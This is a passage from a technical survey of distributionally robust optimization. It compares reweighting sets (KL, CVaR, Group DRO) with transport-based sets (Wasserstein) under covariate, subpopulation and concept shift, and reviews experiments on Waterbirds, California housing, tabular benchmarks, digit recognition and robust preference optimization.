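All these distances are measured from the sample. Even a KL set can contain a small shift in the inputs if it is centered on the population. If an input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, shifting it by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of only 0.02, because nearly every new value was already likely. If 1,000 independent inputs all shift this way, the divergence is 20. Every CVaR set excludes the shift even with one input, because the ratio of the two densities is unbounded. If the inputs fill a bounded range and the shift takes some of them outside it, the KL divergence is again infinite.

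When data are continuous, a training sample and a deployment sample share hardly any points, so the KL divergence between the samples is infinite even when the populations are close. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) deals with this by combining reweighting and transport. It weights the n labelled training cases so that the training inputs are as close as possible, in Wasserstein distance, to an unlabelled sample of deployment inputs. Because it still only reweights the training cases, the method assumes that the support of the deployment distribution lies within that of the training distribution.

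### Mixtures of known groups

The most direct way to represent subpopulation shift is to list the groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) treats the training distribution as a mixture of m groups with distributions P₁, …, P_m and trains against every other mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^m \beta_g P_g \;:\; \beta_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^m \beta_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

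Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) requires a group label for every training example, but not at deployment. The groups come from prior knowledge of spurious correlations. A spurious correlation links a feature to the label in the training data although the feature does not determine it, as when most photographs of waterbirds show water behind the bird.

The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the groups' expected losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The worst-case risk is therefore the expected loss on the worst group. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out that this argument uses the linearity of an expected loss. It does not carry over to an objective that is a ratio of two expectations, because such a ratio is not linear in the mixture weights.

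In the ten-point example, with one group at x = 0 and the other at x = 1, the Group DRO set contains equal weights and gives a worst-case risk of 1. It also contains the distribution that puts all probability at x = 1, even if no one expects that deployment. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* objects that the set offers no flexible control over how conservative it is. Jo and colleagues describe a version that limits how far the proportions β may lie from the training proportions, but they omit the limit from their own method because they assume the deployment proportions are not reliably known.

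Group DRO allows far fewer shifts than other reweighting sets that cover the same groups. Suppose the smallest group makes up 5% of the training data. The CVaR set at α = 0.05 contains every mixture of the groups, but it also contains the distribution that puts all its weight on the 5% of examples with the highest losses, which may be mislabelled examples from several groups. Group DRO keeps the proportions within each group fixed, so the adversary cannot single out those examples, but it also offers no protection if the mix of cases within a group changes.

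The choice of groups also determines which shifts the set contains. Suppose a trainer has bird photographs from two sources, and the background matches the bird in 90% of photographs from the first source and 80% from the second. If each source is a group, every mixture has a match rate between 80% and 90%, so a deployment distribution with a match rate of 10% lies outside the set. If the trainer instead pools the sources and forms four groups from the combinations of bird and background, the mixtures cover every match rate from 0% to 100%.

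*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes Group DRO as interpolating between the sources and invariant learning as trying to extrapolate from them. Invariant learning looks for a representation of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every source. Jo and colleagues mention a 2021 method that stays closer to Group DRO but allows negative weights. With the two bird sources, weights of −7 and 8 give a match rate of 10%. The method still only combines the sources' distributions, so it cannot add inputs that are missing from all of them.

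### Groups with no training examples

The rarer a group is in the training data, the harder it is to reach by reweighting. Suppose the group makes up half of all cases at deployment. If its training share is 5%, a KL set needs a radius of 0.83 to contain the shift. The radius is 1.61 for a share of 1% and 2.76 for 0.1%. It grows slowly as the group becomes rarer, but no radius is large enough if the share is 0, which can happen by chance in a small sample.

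Groups can also be missing because of how people collected the data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) uses a dataset of skin photographs in which coloured patches appear only next to benign growths. A classifier could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a growth is benign. The dataset contains no malignant growths with patches, so the researchers made test images by adding patches to photographs of malignant growths.

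Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, removed groups from Waterbirds, a benchmark that places photographed birds on land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and the smallest of the four groups has 56 of 4,795 images. They made one version with a match rate of 50% and another with 100%, which has no images of a bird on the wrong background. They trained a network on each version by empirical risk minimization, starting from weights learned on a large collection of general photographs.

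| Match rate in training | Accuracy on the worst group | The same with plain grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

When the two groups were absent, accuracy on the worst group fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. The last column shows that the network could still recognise the birds when the background gave no clue. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the right features but its final layer relied too much on the background. Retraining only that layer on a small dataset with balanced groups corrects this, but the dataset must include birds on the wrong background. At a match rate of 100%, the training data contain no such images, so a support-preserving set cannot give them any weight.

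Kim and colleagues tested Group DRO by training on three of a dataset's four groups and measuring accuracy on the fourth. They did this for Waterbirds, CelebA (photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading feature) and Colored MNIST (handwritten digits, with colour as the misleading feature).

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization without the fourth group | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
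| Group DRO without the fourth group | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Group DRO with the fourth group | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

Without the fourth group, Group DRO did better than ordinary training on the first two datasets. On Waterbirds, this is probably because the training data still included the other group of birds on the wrong background, so giving that group more weight made the background less useful. The gap of 26 to 70 percentage points between the last two rows measures how much labelled examples of the missing group add. The true difference may be larger, because Kim and colleagues tuned every method on a few labelled examples from the fourth group.

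### Transport to a missing group

Transport can create a missing group by changing a feature of existing examples. Suppose an image has two coordinates, one for the bird and one for the background, each 0 for land and 1 for water. Half of the training images are landbirds at (0, 0), and the other half are waterbirds at (1, 1). At deployment, half of each kind of bird appear on the other background. An order-infinity set that keeps labels fixed contains this distribution at radius 1.

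But at that radius, the adversary can also change the bird in an image. It can move a landbird image from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which shows a waterbird on land, and keep the label "landbird". It can move a waterbird image to the same point by changing the background. Whichever label a classifier gives at (1, 0), the adversary can move every image with the other label there, so every classifier has a worst-case error of at least 50%. The set contains the deployment distribution, but training against it cannot achieve a lower worst-case error than guessing.

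Now suppose the transport distance weights changes in the bird coordinate ten times as heavily as changes in the background. At radius 1, the bird coordinate can move by at most 0.1. A classifier that uses only the bird then makes no errors under any distribution in the set, while one that uses only the background can be wrong on every image. Whether a transport set is useful therefore depends on whether its distance gives the misleading feature the smaller weight.

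Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, try to learn from data how hard each feature should be to change. They multiply the difference in each feature by a weight of at least 1 before computing the transport cost, so a weight above 1 makes a feature harder to change. They prove that the resulting set lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein set of the same radius. Their algorithm needs training data from several environments. It adjusts the weights to lower the average loss across environments plus a multiple of the largest gap in loss between any two environments. Features whose relation to the label varies between environments should stay easy to change, while stable features should become harder to change.

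This cannot work if the background matches the bird in every image from every environment, because the two coordinates are then identical and the data cannot show which one is misleading. The transport cost has to come from outside knowledge, such as a person's judgement that a bird does not change species when it flies over land.

Jo and colleagues combine both kinds of shift in one set, which lets the group proportions vary freely, as in Group DRO, and lets each example within a group move a limited distance. They measure distance between the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer instead of between pixels, and give each group a radius proportional to 1/√n, where n is its number of training examples. A group with 56 examples thus gets a radius about 4.3 times that of a group with 1,057. The larger radius covers the case where a rare group's few examples represent it poorly. The set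 can include a group missing from the training data only if that group lies within a short distance of an existing one with the same label.

Kim and colleagues' method additionally uses unlabelled inputs from the missing group. It builds ten models from random subsamples of the training data, treats mixtures of their label predictions as the possible label distributions, and lets the unlabelled inputs move a short distance. It reached 87.3% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA, close to Group DRO with full access, but only 7.5% on Colored MNIST. All ten models probably learned from their subsamples to rely on colour, in which case no mixture of their predictions could match the correct rule.

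### Label changes within the training support

Reweighting can represent concept shift only where the training distribution gives every new label some probability. If inputs keep their distribution, the KL divergence between training and deployment is the average over inputs of

$$\sum_y q(y\,|\,x)\,\log\frac{q(y\,|\,x)}{p(y\,|\,x)},$$

which is infinite if some label has q(y | x) above 0 where p(y | x) is 0.

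In Michel's example, the probabilities of a task's two answers swap at deployment. If the answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the swap has a KL divergence of 1.76. A set of that radius also contains every subpopulation that makes up at least 17% of the training distribution. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, the divergence is 4.50, and the set contains subpopulations as small as 1.1%. If the input determines the label, as with clear photographs of cats and dogs, the divergence is infinite.

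A KL set that contains both the original label probabilities and the swapped ones also contains their average, under which both labels are equally likely for every input. The model with the lowest worst-case risk can then do little better than guess, so including such a shift in the set does not produce a useful model. Uncertainty sets help more when the label distribution changes for only some inputs, since the model can then rely on the others.

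Real shifts often combine new inputs and new label distributions. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that predicted which new customers would not buy again within a year. It trained on customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company ran its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and it later applied the model to customers who joined between October 2013 and February 2014. AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random customer who leaves above a random customer who stays, fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a decision-tree method.

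Duan and colleagues found little overlap between the two customer populations in a two-dimensional map of their features. They also found that large email discounts were associated with more departures in the earlier data and fewer in the later data, which they interpret as concept shift. Some customers left and others stayed in each period, so a set that reweights the earlier population could in principle represent a reversed relation. But no offer before October 2012 exceeded 20%. If the later customers received larger discounts, part of the reversal involves inputs absent from the training data, and reweighting cannot represent that part.

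### Concept shift outside the support

The usual definition of concept shift fails for inputs to which the training distribution assigns no probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, start from the fact that the conditional distribution p(y | x) is determined only where the distribution of x places probability. Changing it elsewhere leaves the joint distribution of inputs and labels the same. A training distribution that contains only photographs does not determine the label of a cartoon, so whether the label distribution for cartoons has changed since training is undefined.

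Chen and Xia examine a 2019 bound on deployment error that contains a term for the average disagreement between the training and deployment label rules. The bound takes this average over the training inputs and over the deployment inputs, then uses the smaller value. If each distribution has inputs that the other lacks, neither average is defined, so the term can take arbitrary values and cannot be estimated from any sample.

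Chen and Xia replace the comparison at a single input with a comparison between nearby inputs. They compute a transport plan between the training and deployment inputs, with a small entropy penalty like that of the Sinkhorn distance, which makes the plan unique. The covariate shift is the cost of this plan, and the concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. If the model and the loss change gradually, the deployment error is at most

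$$\text{training error} + L_h L'_\ell \cdot \text{covariate shift} + L_\ell \cdot \text{concept shift},$$

where $L_h$ is the model's steepest rate of change and $L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ are those of the loss in the true label and in the model's output.

The new definition gives an answer for every pair of distributions, but it can give a nonzero concept shift when no label has changed. In the ten-point example, suppose the distance between A and B is 1 and the entropy penalty is negligible. For the changed label, the covariate shift is 0 and the concept shift is 0.1, as expected. For equal weights, both are 0.4, because the transport plan pairs cases at x = 0, which have label A, with cases at x = 1, which have label B, for 40% of the total probability, even though the label at each point has not changed.

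Noisy labels can also inflate the sample estimate of concept shift. If every label is a fair coin toss in both training and deployment, there is no concept shift, but the paired labels still differ half the time, so the estimate is 0.5. Chen and Xia bound this excess in terms of the error that no model can avoid.

They applied the method to a contest on predicting enzymes' thermal stability, which used 60 enzyme families for training and 120 others for testing. They attribute the contestants' difficulties to a large concept shift between families. Part of that measured shift could come from pairing different enzymes, as in the equal-weights example, so the measurement does not show that the same input has different labels in different families.

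One way to construct a set despite this problem is to use inputs from deployment. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes labelled data from several sources and a large unlabelled sample from deployment. Its set fixes the input distribution to that of deployment and allows any mixture of the sources' label distributions given the input. This set is the same as the Group DRO set when the sources and the deployment data all have the same input distribution.

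Guo and colleagues' set contains the deployment distribution only if the same mixture weights give the correct label distribution at every input. The sources' label distributions are undefined at inputs that no source contains, so a fitted model has to extrapolate them. The unlabelled sample therefore adds the missing inputs to the set, but not their labels.

### Shifts and kinds of set

The table applies to sets around a sample. "At a price" means a set large enough to contain the shift also contains many distributions the trainer has no reason to expect. Wasserstein sets use a finite κ unless otherwise noted.

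| Shift | KL, Pearson χ² and CVaR | Group DRO | Total variation | MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known group becomes more common | Possible: its examples only need more weight | Possible: if the trainer has labelled the group | At a price: the same share may go anywhere | At a price: the radius also allows contamination | At a price: the radius grows with the distance between groups |
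| Every input moves slightly | Impossible: the new points have no weight to increase | Impossible: no group contains the new points | At a price: the set must contain every distribution | At a price: the radius also allows contamination | Possible: short moves use little of the radius |
| A few inputs move far | Impossible: the new points have no weight to increase | Impossible: no group contains the new points | Possible: the radius is the share that moves, but the loss must have an upper limit | Possible: distance hardly counts, but the loss must have an upper limit | Possible with order 1; at a price with order infinity, which lets every input move as far |
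| A group absent from training appears | Impossible: it has no examples | Impossible: there is no such group to mix | At a price: its share may go to any input with any label | At a price: its share may go to almost any input with any label | Possible if only cheap features separate it from a known group; otherwise at a price |
| Label proportions change where both labels occur | Possible: both labels have examples | Possible if a mixture of the groups has the new proportions | At a price: the same share may go anywhere | At a price: the radius also allows contamination | At a price: each changed label uses κ, which could pay for moving inputs |
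| A label changes where only one label occurs | Impossible: no example has the new label | Impossible: no group has the new label there | At a price: the same share may go anywhere | At a price: the kernel must also compare labels | At a price set by κ; impossible if κ is infinite and the label shares change |
| Unfamiliar inputs arrive with labels that training does not determine | Impossible: the inputs have no weight | Impossible: no group contains the inputs | At a price: every label is allowed for every input | At a price: nearly every label is allowed for distant inputs | At a price: the radius must cover the distance and any change of label |

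## What experiments show about the two kinds of set

Whether an uncertainty set contains the deployment distribution does not determine whether the resulting model is good, so a trainer cannot choose between the two kinds of set from their definitions alone. Few studies have compared both kinds on the same shift, and many of those are by researchers proposing their own method.

### House prices from east to west

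Chen and colleagues made such a comparison to test their contamination set, which lets a share ε of cases fall anywhere in a region learned from the data. They used linear models to predict house prices in the California housing dataset, which covers 20,640 small districts. They sorted the districts by longitude, trained on the eastern half, and tested on the westernmost 20%, leaving out the 30% in between so that training and test districts were not neighbours. The training districts were roughly those from Los Angeles eastward, and the test districts were mostly around San Francisco Bay.

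Longitude is one of the eight inputs, so every test district lies outside the range of the training data. No KL, χ² or CVaR set around the training examples can contain the test distribution.

Chen and colleagues chose each method's radius or penalty by dividing the eastern region into 34 geographic blocks, training on two thirds of them at a time and measuring the error on the rest. As a diagnostic, they also chose the setting with the lowest tail error in the test region, which no real trainer could do. The table gives average absolute errors in units of $10,000. "Worst 2%" is the average over the 2% of test districts with the largest errors.

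| Method | Tuned in the east: average | Tuned in the east: worst 2% | Tuned on the test region: average | Tuned on the test region: worst 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination set | 10.69 | 23.89 | 9.31 | 21.23 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 12.32 | 26.50 | 9.81 | 22.55 |
| Empirical risk minimization | 12.66 | 27.66 | 12.66 | 27.66 |
| KL | 12.66 | 27.64 | 11.11 | 22.41 |
| χ² | 12.68 | 27.68 | 13.13 | 27.77 |
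| CVaR | 12.99 | 27.25 | 11.89 | 26.47 |
| Ridge regression | 13.20 | 27.66 | 9.99 | 23.99 |

With tuning in the east, the KL and χ² sets did no better than empirical risk minimization, and CVaR had a higher average error, as their definitions would suggest. But the KL set tuned on the test region cut the error on the worst 2% by 19%, slightly more than the Wasserstein set did. Its radius was 5, which allows the adversary to put all the weight on 0.7% of the training data, or about 70 eastern districts. Reweighting towards the districts with the worst predictions can therefore help in a region that the set cannot represent. Tuning in the east did not find this setting, probably because held-out eastern blocks resemble the training blocks much more than San Francisco does.

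The Wasserstein result has a simpler explanation. For a linear model with absolute error, training against the order-1 set amounts to

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |y_i - w\cdot x_i - b| + r\sqrt{\|w\|^2 + \sigma_Y^2},$$

where w holds the coefficients and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the training prices. The only effect of the set is a penalty on large coefficients. Such a penalty probably helps here because the test districts lie several standard deviations west of the training average, so any error in the coefficient for longitude grows several-fold. Ridge regression, the standard way to penalise large coefficients under squared error, needs no uncertainty set. When tuned on the test region it achieved 94% of the Wasserstein set's improvement in average error.

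Tuning mattered more than the choice of method. Ridge regression's average error was 13.20 with one way of choosing the penalty and 9.99 with the other, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst methods when all of them used eastern blocks.

The contamination set performed best under both kinds of tuning, but its lead over the Wasserstein set fell from 1.63 to 0.50 when both were tuned on the test region. Chen and colleagues centred their set on a smooth distribution fitted to the data, while the other sets used the training examples themselves. The contamination set's advantage could therefore come from the fitted centre, the contamination, or the coefficient penalty that the contamination term produces.

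Two entries in the table call for caution. Tuning in the east covered CVaR levels α between 0.025 and 0.2, but the best level on the test region was 0.5. The χ² error on the worst 2% is higher with tuning on the test region than without it, which should not happen because a radius of 0 would have matched empirical risk minimization. The wider search may have left out 0, or the entry may be wrong.

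Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with the same split between east and west, so the repetitions measure the randomness in the algorithms, and the evidence about geographic shift comes from a single split of one dataset. Across the repetitions, the standard deviation of the error was 0.00 for empirical risk minimization and 0.72 for the contamination method, which draws random samples from its fitted distribution. The study also gives results for narrower gaps between the regions, where the contamination set kept a favourable balance of average and tail error.

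### Inputs beyond the observed range

Widening the range of a single input makes it possible to calculate how far reweighting can substitute for new points. Zhu and Diehl tested their kernel set on a least-squares problem of this kind. The loss is

$$\|(A_0 + \xi A_1)\theta - b\|^2,$$

where A₀, A₁ and b are fixed, θ is the solution to choose and ξ is an uncertain number. In training, ξ fell between −0.5 and 0.5, and the test range then became wider. Empirical risk minimization did well when the range stayed the same, but deteriorated faster than the kernel method as it widened.

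If ξ is equally likely to take any value between −a and a, the expected loss is

$$\|A_0\theta - b\|^2 + \frac{a^2}{3}\,\|A_1\theta\|^2 .$$

The range therefore affects only the weight on the second term. With a = 0.5 that weight is 0.083. A reweighting set that puts half of the probability near each end of the training range raises it to 0.25, the same weight as a = 0.87. Reweighting can match the expected loss over a range up to 73% wider than the observed one, even though the set contains no distribution that extends beyond the observed range. For a = 1 the weight is 0.333, which no symmetric reweighting can reach, but an order-2 Wasserstein set reaches it at a radius of 0.289.

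This works because the loss is quadratic in ξ, so its values within the training range determine its values outside that range. A neural network's loss has no such fixed shape, so high weights at the edge of the data give less information about the loss beyond it.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a shop that orders five products before it knows demand. Each unit left over costs 3 and each unit short costs 8. The training data were 2,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution with a typical demand of 30 per product. In the test data, 0%, 10% or 20% of cases were spikes in which demand for every product rose at once, to an average of between 90 and 114. About nine of the 2,000 training cases would reach the spike level for any one product, but all five products would rarely reach it together.

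When the test data contained spikes, the contamination set gave the lowest average of the mean cost and its standard deviation. Without spikes, its best setting did about as well as the best alternatives, but a large ε led to excessive orders. By our calculation, a typical spike falls inside the learned region, so the simulated shift is close to the one the set describes.

The same simulation shows the limit of support-preserving sets. One KL method used 50 simulated demand scenarios at a time, and its results stopped changing once the radius passed log 50 (about 3.9), just as the worst case on the ten points stops changing at log 10. Chen and colleagues plotted results for a range of radii instead of choosing one, so the comparison shows what each set can achieve, not what a trainer would get without test data.

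### Concept shift in tabular data

Wang, Liu and colleagues, who were not proposing a new uncertainty set, ran a larger test in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023; published in *Management Science* in 2026). They compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of training and deployment distributions from eight tabular datasets, trying 90,000 configurations in all. Robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones. The type of model (for example, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees) and the hyperparameters affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did.

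Hongseok Namkoong, one of the four researchers, worked with Duchi to develop the reweighting method discussed earlier. He had no obvious reason to understate the benefits of robust training, which makes the negative result more convincing.

Wang and colleagues found that concept shift was the most common shift in their data, although machine learning research has focused on covariate shift. Reweighting sets can represent concept shift wherever the training data contain both labels, so lack of coverage does not fully explain the result.

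Suppose that 40% of people with a given age, education and occupation earn more than $50,000 in the state where a model is trained. A KL set of radius 0.081 around this group contains every share from about 21% to 60%. Empirical risk minimization predicts 40%, but the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss over the set is 50%, since its loss is the same whatever the true share is.

| Share in the new state | Log loss when predicting 40% | Log loss when predicting 50% |
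|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.754 | 0.693 |
| 40% | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| 30% | 0.632 | 0.693 |

The set contains all three shares, but the robust prediction is better only for the first. In a benchmark with many pairs of states, shifts go in both directions, so such gains and losses can cancel out. The adversary assumes a shift in the most harmful direction, but actual shifts often go another way.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) presents 15 prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with its own shift. Its results are a little more favourable to robust methods. Some of these methods reduced the gap between performance on the training and deployment distributions, but they also lowered accuracy on the training distribution, and a smaller gap does not by itself mean better performance at deployment. The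 gap was closely related to changes in label proportions.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, looked for a way to handle concept shift other than changing the uncertainty set. They considered 7,650 shifts between American states in three tasks based on census data: predicting income, whether people had moved home, and whether they had public health insurance. The comparison included KL, χ², Wasserstein and CVaR sets and a unified set. They argue that concept shift is common in tabular data because important variables are missing. For example, two people with the same recorded age and occupation may have different incomes because one lives in a more expensive state.

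Zeng and colleagues turned each record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. Among the shifts where the best method led the runner-up by more than one percentage point, the small network was best in 85% for income, 78% for moving home and 45% for health insurance. In the rest, the best method was one that used the original table, a group that included the five robust sets and several tree-based methods.

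On the insurance task, continuing to train the small network on 32 labelled examples from the new state raised its performance by a further 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest shifts. These examples show in which direction the relation between inputs and labels has shifted, information that a worst-case set does not provide.

The study chose hyperparameters for every method using 32 labelled examples from the new state, an advantage that many trainers lack. With so few examples, though, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Comparing two models on the same examples is less noisy, but the choice of radius still depends partly on chance. Some of the robust sets might therefore do better with more reliable tuning.

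### Neural networks that fit every training example

Reweighting can also fail when the deployment distribution lies inside the uncertainty set. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained neural networks with different weights on the examples. The weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect later faded. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and penalties on large parameters restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, did not.

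The reason is easiest to see in a linear model that predicts θ·x under squared error and has more inputs than training examples. With learning rate η, each training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 2\eta \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

Every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to θ, so if θ starts at zero, it stays a linear combination of them. Suppose two such vectors, θ and θ′, both fit all the examples. Their difference v is also a linear combination of the training inputs, and v·x_i = 0 for every example. This means v·v = 0, so θ and θ′ are the same.

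Training ends at the same model whatever the weights are, provided that every example keeps a positive weight and the training error goes to zero. With the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and the outputs 1 and 2, the result is always θ = (1, 1, 1). Weights of 99% and 1% only change how quickly the model learns each example.

Classification under log loss gives a similar result. Once a model classifies an example correctly by a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying the example's weight by 10 has the same effect as reducing its margin by log 10, or about 2.3. As margins grow during training, this fixed difference matters less and less.

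Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended this analysis in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their theory covers linear models and very wide neural networks trained with methods that keep changing the weights during training, as distributionally robust methods do. They found that the resulting models are close to those from empirical risk minimization, even with a small added penalty that hardly affects training accuracy.

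The worst-case objective over a support-preserving set also cannot distinguish between models that fit the data perfectly, because they all have a worst-case risk of zero. Over a Wasserstein set, their worst-case risks can differ, as with the two models that had equal losses on the ten points. This is a reason to use a set that moves points even when the expected shift only changes the proportions of known groups.

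Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who introduced Group DRO for neural networks, found that regularization can make reweighting effective. Their networks could fit every group in the training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new cases from the rare groups. When they combined Group DRO with a stronger penalty on the parameters than usual, or stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. Regularization keeps the network from fitting every example, so the groups still have different losses and reweighting them can affect training. Strong regularization without Group DRO did not produce this gain, so, unlike in the housing test, regularization was necessary but did not replace the robust objective.

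Later work has confirmed that reweighting can matter when the model's fit to the training data is limited. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, described earlier, retrains only the final layer on balanced data. In a 2026 test, Chen and colleagues used a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs to detect toxic online comments. The training set has several hundred thousand comments, far too many for this classifier to fit perfectly. They measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups, each pairing one of eight identities a comment may mention with one of the two labels.

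| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Contamination without group labels | 89.9% | 18.5% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| χ² | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO with contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

All 16 groups occur in training, so support-preserving sets can represent a shift towards any of them. Consistent with this, CVaR and χ² did much better than empirical risk minimization on the worst group without using group labels in the training objective, and Group DRO, which does use them, did better still. However, Chen and colleagues used group labels in separate validation data to choose the robustness setting for every method that has one.

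The combined method's lead is not evidence for support expansion. In theory, its contamination term is the highest loss anywhere in the learned region, but the implementation approximates this with the highest loss among the training comments in each batch, so the adversary never uses an unseen comment. The gain must therefore come from putting extra weight on difficult observed comments within and across the groups. The method's worst-group accuracy of 51.6% is also close to random guessing on a task with two answers. Chen and colleagues kept the comment representation simple so that only the training objectives would differ, and did not try to match the best available classifiers.

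### Training on one set of digits and testing on others

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) tested transport on inputs from new sources. They trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on digits from photographs of house numbers, MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, computer-generated digits, and handwritten digits from American mail (the USPS dataset).

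One method repeatedly creates new training images by changing existing ones to raise the loss, while keeping their labels. The transport cost depends on the distance between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer instead of between pixels, so an image's pixels can change considerably if the network still represents it in a similar way. The method improved accuracy on the three datasets that look least like MNIST, but made little difference on USPS, which also consists of grayscale handwritten digits.

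Volpi and colleagues could not know in advance which transport penalty would suit an unseen dataset, so they also trained several networks with different penalties and, for each test image, used the prediction of the most confident one. This avoids tuning on the test data, but a fair comparison with a single network trained by empirical risk minimization has to account for the advantage of using an ensemble.

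Later studies used the same test. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, reported average accuracies over the four datasets of about 49% for empirical risk minimization, 55% for Volpi and colleagues' method, and 59% for their own method, which also uses adversarial changes but encourages larger ones. *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (2021) reported about 74% for a method that trains a separate module to produce images in new styles.

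All these methods add inputs that do not occur in MNIST, yet their gains range from 6 to 25 percentage points, so support expansion alone accounts for little of the final accuracy. The resemblance between the new images and those in the deployment datasets matters more. MNIST differs from house numbers in colour and texture, so a module that varies style has an advantage here that it might not have if, for example, the deployment digits were written in an unfamiliar way.

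The result also depends on how well an algorithm finds the worst case, so two experiments with the same uncertainty set can train on quite different images. *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) shows that a common method of transport training moves each point uphill on the loss minus the transport penalty, without randomness, and can therefore stop at a local peak. The paper proposes algorithms that can leave a local peak by adding random noise to the moves, or by removing some of the moved points and duplicating others. If a poor choice of penalty leads to unrealistic images, the trainer can use images from an earlier stage of the search instead of starting again.

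### Preference data for language models

Direct preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one answer as better. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that preferences differ between regions and groups and change over time, so a model's users may not agree with the people who supplied its training data.

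One study developed two robust versions of preference optimization, one with a KL set and one with a Wasserstein set. The KL version gives preference pairs weights that grow exponentially with the model's loss on them. The Wasserstein version approximates the worst case by adding a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the inputs. Both versions did better than ordinary preference optimization when the preferences in evaluation differed from those in training.

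The KL set fits a shift of this kind if the training data include choices from every relevant group of people. Suppose that 70% of the choices come from people who want short answers and 30% from people who want detailed ones, and that these shares are reversed at deployment. The KL divergence is 0.34, so a set of moderate radius contains the shift. If nobody in the training data prefers detailed answers, no radius is large enough to contain it.

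The Wasserstein result is harder to interpret. A penalty on the steepness of the loss protects against small changes in the representation of a prompt or an answer, but a change in what people want can reverse the label without changing the text. The gain may therefore come from regularization, which can help whenever a model overfits its preference data. Telling whether it comes from regularization or from robustness to changing preferences would require a comparison with another well-tuned penalty.

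### How the radius and the comparisons affect the results

Each of these experiments required choosing a radius. Duan and colleagues note that deployment data are often unavailable while a model is being developed, as in their online retailer example. Researchers instead choose the radius using held-out training data, as in the housing test, or a few labelled deployment cases, as in the tests on American states. Held-out training data favour radii that suit small shifts, while the labelled deployment cases could also be used to retrain the model.

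Robust training may not help even with the right radius. In another run of the earlier two-product simulation, Li and colleagues kept the true size of the shift fixed and tried radii from one third of that size to four times it. Robust training generally reduced the loss when demand rose mainly for the product with the higher shortage cost. When demand rose mainly for the other product, it nearly matched ordinary training at small radii and did worse as the radius grew.

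Researchers who test their own method also make choices that affect the methods they compare it with, such as the solver and the range of radii for each method. In the housing experiment, the search range for CVaR left out the setting that later proved best for it. Including tuning, the KL method took 42 seconds in that experiment, the Wasserstein method 6 and the contamination method 1.4. But Chen and colleagues used an existing software package for KL and their own formulation for contamination, so the times depend on the code as well as on the sets.

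The broad tabular benchmark was not designed to support a new uncertainty set, but it has limits too. Most of its shifts change the relation between inputs and labels, whereas robust sets have succeeded most clearly when rare groups become more common or when inputs change in ways that the transport distance describes well. Its negative result applies to the shifts that analysts of tabular data are likely to meet, and does not contradict the gains on rare groups of comments or photographs.
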